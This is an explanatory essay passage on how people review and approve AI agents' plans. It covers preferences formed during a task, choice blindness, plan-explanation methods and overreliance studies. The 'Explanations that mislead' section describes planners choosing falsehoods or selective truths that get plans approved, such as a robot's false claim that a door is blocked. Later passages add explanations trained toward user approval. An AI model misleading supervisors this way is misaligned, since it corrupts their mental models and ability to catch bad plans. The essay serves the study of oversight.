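Users don't have numerical ratings for every situation, so nobody can run this procedure on them directly. An everyday equivalent of the third test is to ask whether the outcome of each choice would satisfy whoever made it. A user who insists on the 08:00 train finds no train at the platform and is unhappy by their own standard, so that dispute was about facts. When a user chooses the 09:00 flight and an agent that considers only price chooses the 06:00 one, each outcome satisfies whoever chose it, so that dispute is about preferences.

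### Preferences that form during the task

In the cases so far, the user already had a preference that the plan could conflict with. But psychologists have long argued that people often construct preferences while choosing, and may not know what shaped those preferences. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position as a reason. Instead, they described differences in the stockings.

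In *Beyond expert users* (2026), Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin tested how much people can say about what they want before they see any options. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could state a preference or ask for examples or a technical explanation, and all of them asked for help with at least one feature. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. The researchers counted any preference a participant wrote down, so the study doesn't show how well considered these preferences were or how long they lasted.

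Clarifying questions are therefore limited, because users can't answer questions about features they have never thought about. Saracay and colleagues also tested shopping agents with simulated users who had to learn about some features before they could form a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given every preference at the start, but after five turns of conversation with a simulated user, the two together chose it only 27.6% of the time. Sometimes the agent's report included the right item, but the user hadn't learned enough to recognise it. A supervisor can face the same problem when a good plan and a bad one differ in something the supervisor doesn't yet understand.

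Real users of agents change their criteria as well. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, seven of them updated their goals after seeing partial or full results. For example, five added dishes to an order once they saw the menu, and one settled for five recipes after noticing that the agent had found only five of six. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Daily ticket prices varied, and the three participants who noticed this wanted different calculations, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. A reviewer would need to know which calculation the participant wanted before calling an answer wrong.

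*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel agents, includes such changes in its simulated users. Some preferences are impossible to satisfy, so the agent has to explain this and negotiate a fallback. Others form only when the agent mentions something relevant. The Amsterdam user has one of each, since the 90-euro train is unavailable and the 06:00 departure makes them think about early starts. These two kinds were the hardest for all five models tested. Even the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Newer models have overtaken it, but part of the difficulty remains for any model, because an opening instruction can't contain a preference the user hasn't formed yet.

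### Choice blindness

People can also fail to object when they receive something other than what they chose, which is called choice blindness. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw 15 pairs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when everything they said later is counted. They explained the choices they hadn't made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones, and sometimes gave reasons that could apply only to the face they had rejected.

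Later experiments found that people often report more manipulation when asked afterwards. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computer version run in Singapore, participants reported 16.9% of the swaps immediately, but by the end three quarters of participants had reported a manipulation. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants reported 18.9% of swaps immediately and 60.9% at some point. Warning participants in advance led them to notice swaps sooner but not more often.

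*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) argues that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. Participants reported 56% of swaps at the time with colour photographs and 60% with faces. Afterwards, they correctly picked out about two thirds of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, though far fewer with faces (29%) than with colour photographs (83%). Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they spoke up. Some had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. Memory tests after the fact are indirect evidence, but the original 13% probably understates how often people notice.

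A supervisor may let an error in a plan through because they didn't notice it or because they noticed it but didn't object, and these failures need different remedies. The catch rate doesn't distinguish between them, because it counts only the errors the supervisor stops. For example, a user might see the wrong flight in a permission prompt, assume they clicked the wrong button earlier, and allow the payment. This counts as a missed error even though the user saw it.

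The experiment closest to AI oversight had one of the lowest detection rates. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 cases, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer in place of the chosen one, and participants detected 9% of these swaps. However, the texts were unfamiliar, and participants couldn't see the two answers side by side when explaining their choice. People do much better with things they know and care about. Children choosing between familiar chocolate brands detected about 85% of swaps in a study cited by Grassi and colleagues. A traveller would probably notice a ticket to the wrong city, but might not notice that the agent had booked the other of two similar hotels.

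### Stating preferences and showing them

If people struggle to describe what they want, an agent might learn more from their choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared written instructions with choices in a study of 267 people. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of the new choices when given only a person's earlier choices, and 71% when given only their instructions. Two well-selected choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

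The advantage of choices over instructions is small but reliable. A copy given no information about the person predicted 65%; choices added nine percentage points and instructions added six. Instructions seem to do worse more because of how people write them than because of language itself, since instructions that Claude wrote from the same earlier choices reached 73%.

Results varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with no difference for the rest. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56% correctly judged which one, not significantly more than by guessing.

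Predictions from choices had a larger accuracy advantage over predictions from instructions for people whose decisions were hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. For example, someone might prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, yet prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. The theory implies that dividing both probabilities by four should not reverse the preference. Three quarters of participants showed at least one such inconsistency. Each additional inconsistency lowered the accuracy of predictions from instructions by 4.1 points and of predictions from choices by 2.6.

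Lotteries are much simpler than travel plans, but an agent could use a record of accepted and rejected plans in a similar way. The record is informative only if the user read the plans. If they approved plans out of habit, the agent would learn that its mistakes are what the user wants. Past choices can also omit relevant preferences. For example, a year of train bookings wouldn't reveal a dislike of early flights. Showing this user the 06:00 and 09:00 flights side by side would help them form a preference and reveal it to the agent.

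### Whether preferences are the right standard

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong goal for an AI system. In their account, people build preferences out of reasons and values, which are more basic. People may also hold values that they can't trade off on a single scale. The 80-euro figure in the Amsterdam example depends on such a scale, but someone who would miss breakfast with a sick child by leaving at dawn may be unable to put a price on that breakfast. Because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts, an instruction to satisfy them doesn't specify which ones. The paper also rejects the off-switch game's model of humans as noisily rational, because people's errors are systematic as well as random.

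Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards that fit their social role, such as the standard of a good assistant. The people a system affects would negotiate and agree on these standards.

A defender of user review can accept most of this. The user only has to judge one plan, not rank everything they might want, and their reasons can include ones without a price. If people form preferences when they see real options, that is a reason to show them the options before the agent acts. A general standard also can't settle whether an hour of sleep is worth 50 euros to this traveller. A good human assistant would ask, so the user's right to refuse can be part of the role that the critics recommend.

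However, this reply makes approval less conclusive. If the order of items on a screen can affect a choice, as with the stockings, a "yes" is evidence that the plan suits the user, but not proof. The catch rate *d* also becomes harder to define, because it depends on which plans conflict with the supervisor's preferences, and a preference formed during review may depend on how the interface presents the plan. Researchers can measure *d* most reliably with plans that the user would reject under any reasonable presentation, such as a ticket for the wrong day.

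### Plans that harm other people

Suppose the meeting time is uncertain, so the agent plans to reserve refundable seats on four flights and cancel three the night before. This suits the user, but other travellers may find the flights full. The catch rate depends only on the supervisor's preferences, so approving this plan counts as correct. Even a supervisor with a perfect catch rate and no false rejections could approve many plans that harm others, because they would stop only the harms they know and care about.

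One response is to add up everyone's preferences and choose the plan with the best total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a total may not reflect people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that computing the best plan is intractable. Under their alternative, the agent would need the user's approval and also have to follow standards the user can't waive. Someone else, such as the developer, the airline or a regulator, would then need the power to stop a plan the user has approved. It's debatable whether reserving four seats breaks a reasonable standard, since airlines choose to sell refundable tickets, but the user and the agent shouldn't settle that alone.

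## How an explanation can reveal a disagreement

A user who refuses the 06:00 flight because they think the train is cheaper lacks a fact that the agent has, and an agent that ranks flights by price alone may not know what else matters to the user. Explaining the plan can correct the user's mistake. It can also reveal what the agent doesn't know about the user, but only if the explanation includes something the user can object to. Most research on explaining plans has focused on giving users facts they lack.

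### Model reconciliation

Older planning programs explained a plan by showing how it followed from their own description of the task. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called this a soliloquy because it ignores what the listener believes. They start instead from the supervisor's mental model, which is what the supervisor believes about the task, the options and what each action would do.

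A model consists of a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions. Each action has preconditions (what must be true before the agent can take it), effects and a cost. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, or infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal. The agent finds the lowest-cost plan, π, in its own model, and the supervisor judges π in their mental model. If the supervisor can think of a lower-cost plan, or believes that π won't work, they need an explanation.

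An explanation is a set of changes to the supervisor's model. It is complete if, in the updated model,

cost of π = cost of the cheapest plan

At that point the supervisor can't think of a better plan. Every change must also bring the supervisor's model closer to the agent's, so the agent can't say anything that contradicts its own model. Chakraborti and colleagues call this model reconciliation.

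Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. A supervisor who knows none of this sees the plan "pick up the block, tuck, move, put down the block" and wonders why the robot tucks. Telling the supervisor that moving requires a tucked arm fully explains the plan, with no need to mention the torso.

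### Finding the smallest sufficient explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues search for the shortest complete explanation, because a list of every difference between the two models might be long and mostly irrelevant to the plan. Their program starts with the supervisor's model and tries single changes, then pairs, and so on. It solves the whole task again after each attempt and stops at the first set of changes that makes π the optimal plan.

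These explanations can be much shorter than the full list of differences. In test problems about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten ways, but an explanation needed only two or three changes. However, ten differences allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible models, and checking each one means solving a planning problem. On one of the block problems, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

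A short explanation can also stop working when the supervisor learns more. If Fetch's supervisor later hears that the robot must lower its torso before moving, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking lowers the torso. A longer explanation that covered the torso would have kept working whatever else they learned about the robot. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic.

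The method makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows the supervisor's mental model and that the supervisor can plan as well as the agent. The first assumption fails in the Amsterdam example, and the second is rarely true of a person comparing forty web searches.

### Explaining the Amsterdam plan

If the user knows about both flights, their model differs from the agent's in two ways. In the user's model, the 08:00 train runs, and leaving before 07:00 is as bad as paying an extra 80 euros. With that penalty included, the totals are 90 euros for the train, 230 for the 09:00 flight, and 180 + 80 = 260 for the 06:00 flight.

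Suppose first that the agent knew all this. Correcting only the user's belief about the train would make the 09:00 flight cheapest, at 230. Removing only the penalty for an early start would leave the train cheapest, at 90. The 06:00 flight is cheapest only after both changes, so the smallest complete explanation would be that the railway has cancelled the train and that the user doesn't mind getting up early. The user would see at once that the second part is false. The method treats the preference as an error in the user's model, although the error is in the agent's.

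The actual agent has no information about the 80 euros, so in its estimate of the user's model the three options cost 90, 180 and 230 euros. One change to that model is then enough, and the agent tells the user that the railway has cancelled the 08:00 train. This message is true and brief, answers what a puzzled user would ask, and removes the belief disagreement. But it mentions neither the 09:00 flight nor the agent's disregard for departure times. A user who expected to take the train may never have looked up flights. To that user, the 06:00 flight now looks like the obvious substitute, so the message encourages approval.

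To reveal the disagreement about preferences, the explanation has to state that the agent compared the options on price alone and that a 09:00 flight costs 50 euros more. The user can then compare 230 euros for the later flight with 260 for the early one, which includes the 80 euros that avoiding the early start is worth to them. They don't need to know that exact figure, only that avoiding the early start is worth more than 50 euros to them.

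An explanation can also meet the formal definition of success without resolving the disagreement. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) distinguishes a person's own model of the task from their model of the agent's task, and reconciliation applies to the latter. A user who knows that the agent always looks for the lowest fare would understand why it chose the 06:00 flight and still not want to take it.

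### The 2018 human study

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea on people. In the first of two experiments, participants played a robot inside a damaged building. For each of 12 plans, they saw the robot's map, its planned route and a teammate's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to show that the route was correct and the best available. The 12 people with no limit on information mostly corrected every difference between the maps. Another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. People who try to be brief therefore seem to choose much as the algorithm does.

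In the second experiment, 27 people each played a commander outside the building, using a map that might be out of date. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best or merely workable. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. They could spend 5 points on an explanation, which corrected their map, or pass without losing points. They were also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route.

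Participants who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer. They could also tell a complete explanation from one that showed only that the route would work. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased.

The experiment suggests that correcting people's mental models helps them recognise good plans, which should lower the false rejection rate *f* in plan review. It didn't measure the catch rate *d* for plans that went against their preferences. Every route was possible, despite the warning, and everyone judged routes by the same standard, so no preference disagreement could arise. Higher trust was appropriate for this robot, but it would be a problem with one that often made bad plans.

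### Contrastive questions

The agent can let the supervisor ask questions, so that it doesn't have to guess what they don't know. When people ask why a plan contains something, they usually have an alternative in mind, called the foil. An explanation that addresses the wrong foil doesn't answer their question. In one story, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. His answer explained why he chose banks over other places, when the question was why he robbed at all.

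In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) collected 168 questions from 15 people who had watched plans in three scenarios. About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision. People most often asked why the plan included a certain action at all (75 questions).

Their system answers such questions by planning again:

1. The user asks a question, such as "Why leave before seven?"
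2. The system turns the foil into a constraint, here that the journey must start at 07:00 or later.
3. It adds the constraint to the original planning model, and the planner solves the restricted problem.
4. The interface shows both plans side by side, with their costs and differences, and the user can accept one or ask another question.

In the Amsterdam case, the restricted problem gives the 09:00 flight for 230 euros. The agent rates this plan worse than the original, as it always will unless the two tie, because a planner that finds the best plan can't do better with fewer plans to choose from. But the new plan is better by the user's standard, since it is cheaper than the original 260 euros. Comparing the two plans therefore reveals the preference disagreement, even though the agent has no model of the user.

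A contrastive question reveals only what the user thinks to ask about. In this case, the user doesn't need to know that the 09:00 flight exists, but they have to ask about the departure time. If they ask "Why not the train?", the planner finds no plan that uses the 08:00 train, and the user learns only that it isn't running. They may then approve the 06:00 flight, just as they might have after the shortest reconciliation message.

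Krarup and colleagues expect some of these conversations to end in rejection. They note that users may have preferences missing from the model and may conclude that their own plan is better than anything the planner offers. Real planners also miss good plans, so forcing the foil sometimes produces a plan that is better even by the agent's standard, which exposes a plain mistake. In tests on standard problems, the median extra planning time compared with the original problem was under four seconds for every problem.

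### Choosing the plan the supervisor expects

In explicable planning, an agent can avoid having to explain itself by choosing a plan that already makes sense to the supervisor. *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) describes one method, in which a program generates workable plans up to a cost limit, then searches them for those closest to what people expect.

Matching a person's expectations can make a robot's route much worse. In the 2018 study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed explanations of 2.5 facts on average. The routes that matched the commander's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, nearly three times as much. *Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) proposes trading off the cost of the plan against the length of the explanation. In the 2018 study, routes chosen this way had a cost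 of 8.5 and needed one fact. Even when the robot took the expected route, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

In the Amsterdam case, the expected plan is the train, which isn't available, and the closest substitute depends on how the agent measures similarity. The 06:00 flight is closer to the train in price, and the 09:00 flight is closer in departure time. An agent that considers only price would again pick the wrong flight.

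The larger problem for oversight is that an expected plan gives the supervisor no reason to look more closely. Suppose the train was running after all, and the agent also knew of a 40-euro coach that would suit the user equally well. If the agent proposed the train because the user expected it, the user would probably approve within seconds and never find out that they had overpaid by 50 euros. A surprising plan takes longer to review, but the surprise may lead the user to discover that they or the agent were wrong about something.

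### Explaining for acceptance and for detection

According to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020), an explanation that answers "Why not this other plan?" must let the person verify that the other plan either doesn't solve the problem as required or is no better than the agent's. By this definition, "You're right, yours is better" is not an explanation. The definition is reasonable if the agent's model is correct and only the listener needs to learn something, but a supervisor has to allow for the possibility that the agent is wrong.

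An explanation meant to make a plan acceptable contains different facts from one meant to help the user reject a faulty plan. The search for the smallest complete explanation adds facts only until the plan looks best, so it leaves out facts that only count against the plan. For example, suppose the agent has seen that the 06:00 flight was late on four of the last ten days, but gives delays no weight. The shortest explanation would omit this, although it might be what the user most needs to know. An explanation meant to help the user find faults would put such facts first.

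The two aims pull *d* and *f* in different directions. Take the earlier example in which 80% of plans are worth +10 and 20% are worth −30, so that review adds 6*d* − 8*f* before the cost of looking. The effects of the explanations below are invented to show the tradeoff:

| Explanation | *d* | *f* | Plans approved | What review adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.10 | 80% | 2.8 |
| Aimed at acceptance | 0.4 | 0.02 | 90% | 2.2 |
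| Aimed at detection | 0.8 | 0.15 | 72% | 3.6 |

A developer who judged explanations by approval rate or user satisfaction would choose the one aimed at acceptance, which gets the most approvals but gives the worst results. If only 2% of plans were bad, however, the order of the results would reverse. Review would then add about 0.04 with the acceptance explanation and lose about 1.0 with the detection explanation, because almost every objection would block a good plan. Explaining for acceptance is also right for the colleague who doesn't mind early starts and objects only because they haven't heard about the train.

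The formal work can be adapted to detect disagreements. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017 that the person might respond to an explanation by negotiating, for instance to change the robot's model, instead of updating their own. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a calculation an agent could use to decide when to invite an objection. An agent that is unsure of the supervisor's mental model can keep a set of possible models, each with a probability. The robustness of an explanation is the total probability of the models in which the explanation makes the plan look best.

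Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that this user cares only about price and a 30% chance that they mind early starts as much as the Amsterdam user does. The news about the train has a robustness of 0.7. Sreedharan and colleagues would raise this figure by adding information or asking the person questions. Adding information works when the person is missing facts, but no fact about the flight will make this user want to get up early. If the user hasn't heard of the 09:00 flight, the remaining 0.3 is the probability of a missed disagreement, so the agent has good reason to show the user that flight.

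### Explanations that mislead

Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out in a 2017 paper that an agent able to predict which facts will make a plan acceptable can also predict which falsehoods will. If the changes to the user's model no longer have to agree with the agent's model, the same search can produce explanations that the agent has recorded as false. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

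In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people about misleading teammates on a search-and-rescue team. In one scenario, a teammate asks about a strange detour. The honest explanation lists several piles of rubble, while a shorter but false one says that a single door is blocked. Across the scenarios, participants split into two camps, for and against misleading a teammate for the good of the team. It made little difference to them whether a human or a robot misled a human, but they were more comfortable with misleading a robot.

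The lie about the door would harm oversight even though the route is good, because the commander would judge every later plan using a map that now contains an error. They might reject a sensible route through that door or approve a long detour around it.

Requiring every statement to be true rules out this lie but still allows the true message about the cancelled train, which can lead the user to approve the wrong flight. A monotonic explanation is a stronger safeguard because nothing else in the agent's model can overturn it, so the agent can't mislead the user by concealing something it knows. But neither safeguard protects the user from what the agent has failed to consider. The Amsterdam agent's model doesn't include the user's dislike of early starts, so the message about the train passes both tests.

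An explanation can also be true without being the reason for the agent's choice. Participants in the rescue study strongly supported one such explanation, which made a correct general statement about the building but had played no part in the planning. A supervisor who relies on it may check something that did not affect the plan.

### What an explanation for detection should contain

Each kind of error calls for different information. For the Amsterdam plan, a useful explanation would include:

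- The assumptions behind the plan. The agent ranked the options by price alone, took "before 14:00" to mean landing by then, and assumed that the meeting was still in Amsterdam. The user can correct any of these without knowing much about flights.
- The best rejected alternatives, and why the agent rejected them. The railway has cancelled the 08:00 train, and the 09:00 flight costs 50 euros more.
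- The expected effects of the plan. The airline will charge 180 euros for a ticket that the user can't return, and the user will have to leave home in the middle of the night. "A 06:00 flight" implies this, but a hurried reader may not work it out.
- What the agent did not check. It didn't look at coaches, luggage fees or whether the user could join by video.

The last item matters because "there is no later flight" and "I found no later flight" are different claims. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) studies a formal version of this problem in systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, such as a moving robot. No algorithm can determine whether a plan exists for every problem of this kind, so a planner's failure to find a plan doesn't show that none exists. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove that no plan exists. A travel agent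 that searched two websites has no such proof, so it should tell the user that there may still be a later flight.

The list can't include everything, since the user would then be back to reading the transcript of forty web searches. A sensible rule is to show an alternative if it would be the best choice under a preference the user might plausibly have. The 09:00 flight qualifies because many people would pay 50 euros to sleep longer. A 07:30 flight for 400 euros probably doesn't. In one method from the survey by Chakraborti and colleagues, the user names a property they want the plan to have, and the planner works out which other properties follow from it. For this trip, leaving after 07:00 means paying at least 230 euros, so the user can see what their preference would cost.

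Experiments are needed to test whether people read such lists and catch more errors with them. The formal argument shows only that the information would be enough for a user who considered it.

### Agents without an explicit model

Model reconciliation needs two models written in a formal language, and an agent built on a language model usually has neither. Its knowledge of the task is spread across its instructions, its search results and the network's weights, so a program has no list of preconditions and costs to change one at a time.

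One solution is to write the model down as a formal planning problem. *LLMs as Planning Formalizers* (2025) surveys systems in which a language model translates a request into such a problem and a conventional planner solves it. The search for explanations and the contrastive method then work as before. The planner can also guarantee that its plan is correct, but only for the problem as written. If the translation leaves out the user's dislike of early starts, the planner can prove that the 06:00 flight is optimal, but the proof won't show that the flight suits the user. A supervisor would do better to check the translated goals and costs than the proof.

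A second approach uses a language model to guess where the user and the robot differ. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) gives a language model the user's question and the robot's records of objects and its surroundings. The model predicts what the user has wrong or doesn't know, for example that the robot is unaware of an object. The system needs no formal model of the user, and it can explain more than why a plan is best. However, it no longer guarantees that the explanation is complete or the shortest possible.

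Developers could also train a system on people's reactions. When no model of the user is available, *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) learns a simple model to identify which information will help the user evaluate a decision correctly. The 2020 survey warns that such explanations may end up being whatever satisfies users, true or not. The same risk applies to a language model trained on users' approval, since an explanation would earn the same reward whether the plan it got accepted was good or bad.

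The contrastive method carries over most easily, because the agent only has to plan again with an extra instruction, such as "leave after seven". But the comparison is less reliable than with a formal planner. The agent may search less thoroughly for the alternative, which would make its first plan look better than it is. The new plan may also differ simply because the agent ran a second time, so a fair test would repeat the original request as well. The fares and times in the new plan are at least easy to verify.

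All of these methods still need a way to determine who is mistaken when a user objects. In *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose using a language model for this. When the person interrupts or does something the robot didn't predict, the language model determines which side lacks information and which facts would resolve the difference. The system then either updates the robot's model or tells the person what they were missing and asks them to restate it. These facts can include preferences, so the robot can also learn what the user wants.

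Moorman and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, but reported no results. Both start with correct but incomplete information, so the experiment wouldn't test what happens when one of them is wrong. When the Amsterdam user asks "Why so early?", the agent's response depends on whether the language model concludes that the user or the agent lacks a fact. The agent will reply that the 06:00 flight is the cheapest if the user lacks one, and will ask whether the user would pay 50 euros more to leave at nine if the agent does.

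## Whether explanations help people find errors

A supervisor can have all the information needed to reject a plan and still approve it, because they skimmed the explanation or took its presence as a sign of quality. Accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong is called overreliance. Researchers measure it by showing people AI output that contains errors and counting how many they catch. In plan review, more overreliance means a lower catch rate *d*.

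### What studies of AI advice found

Many of these experiments date from before agents were common. Typically, an AI system recommended an answer to a single question and a person made the final decision. In early studies, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, which seemed to favour explanations but doesn't show that people could recognise the AI's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in those studies was far more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone judged 51% of hotel reviews correctly as genuine or fake, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. The people with help would have scored higher if they had accepted all of the AI's answers.

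Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as their participants. People judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with about 100 people in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time.

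For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the similar totals don't show. In plan review, this would mean a lower false rejection rate *f* and a lower catch rate *d*. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in one maze out of five. For some participants, it also explained its suggestion by highlighting the path to that exit. When the exit was wrong, the path went through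 a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. When the AI instead described the path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer paid more.

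The maze is a favourable case, since a wrong explanation always contained a visible mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A path through a maze does this, while a list of the factors behind a prediction that someone will reoffend does not, even if it describes the AI's reasoning accurately. Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. The theory fits the maze studies well, but the 29 results aren't an independent test of it, because Fok and Weld devised it to make sense of the same literature.

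Language models can write fluent reasons for almost any answer, and people still tend to accept more answers when they see those reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw the model's full reasoning judged 64.5% of its answers correct, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. Weaker language models acting as judges also accept more answers when they see the reasoning, according to *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026).

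### How an explanation can do harm

Higher acceptance can be good or bad, depending on the stakes. In the earlier example, where 20% of plans were bad, the explanation aimed at acceptance reduced the share of good plans rejected (*f*) from 0.10 to 0.02, but it also reduced the share of bad plans caught (*d*) from 0.6 to 0.4. The net effect was to lower the value of review from 2.8 to 2.24.

An experimenter who counted correct decisions would still report that the explanation helped. The supervisor decides correctly on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 84% of plans without the explanation and 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 86.4% with it. Accuracy rises while the outcome gets worse, because approving a bad plan loses three times as much as blocking a good one. A study that reports only accuracy therefore doesn't show whether an explanation improves oversight.

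This explanation would still be worth using if fewer than about 12% of plans were bad, because the good plans it rescued would then outweigh the bad ones it let through. It would also be worth using if it saved the supervisor time worth more than 0.56 per plan.

### Three studies of a web-using agent

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied how well people find errors made by an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

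In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and reviewed its work with the normal interface. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. Many errors survived review, but the counts measure how the person and agent did together, so they don't show what share of the agent's errors participants caught.

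The errors were usually small. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the agent logged three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart held only two. Some people saw a warning sign and did nothing. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

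Participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. Another display described the answer in a few sentences, with citations linking to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member wouldn't bring guests. Participants saw finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct.

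| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The list did best on both measures but took the longest. However, each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the list's errors may have been easier to catch. Each catch rate also comes from only 23 judgements. The ranking is therefore a reason to test the list further, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues did.

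Their third study added requirements, assumptions and a short summary to the full trace, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the standard one.

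In this small sample, the slight gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections. The averages in the paper imply that these fell from two of 24 to none with the new interface, while participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%) with either interface.

The new interface also made participants more confident, especially when they were wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 among those who had accepted a wrong answer and fell slightly, from 5.05 to 4.71, among those who had accepted a right one. With the standard interface, people felt less sure when they had missed an error, which could have prompted a cautious user to look again. The new interface removed this difference. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that an interface can weaken a useful warning without changing the share of errors people catch.

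### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often justified this by saying that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". The process may well have been reasonable in many cases, because an agent can search the right site, open the right page and compare the right things, and still misread a number. A flowchart shows that the agent took a step, but not whether the step succeeded. This could explain why the display most focused on the process had the lowest catch rate.

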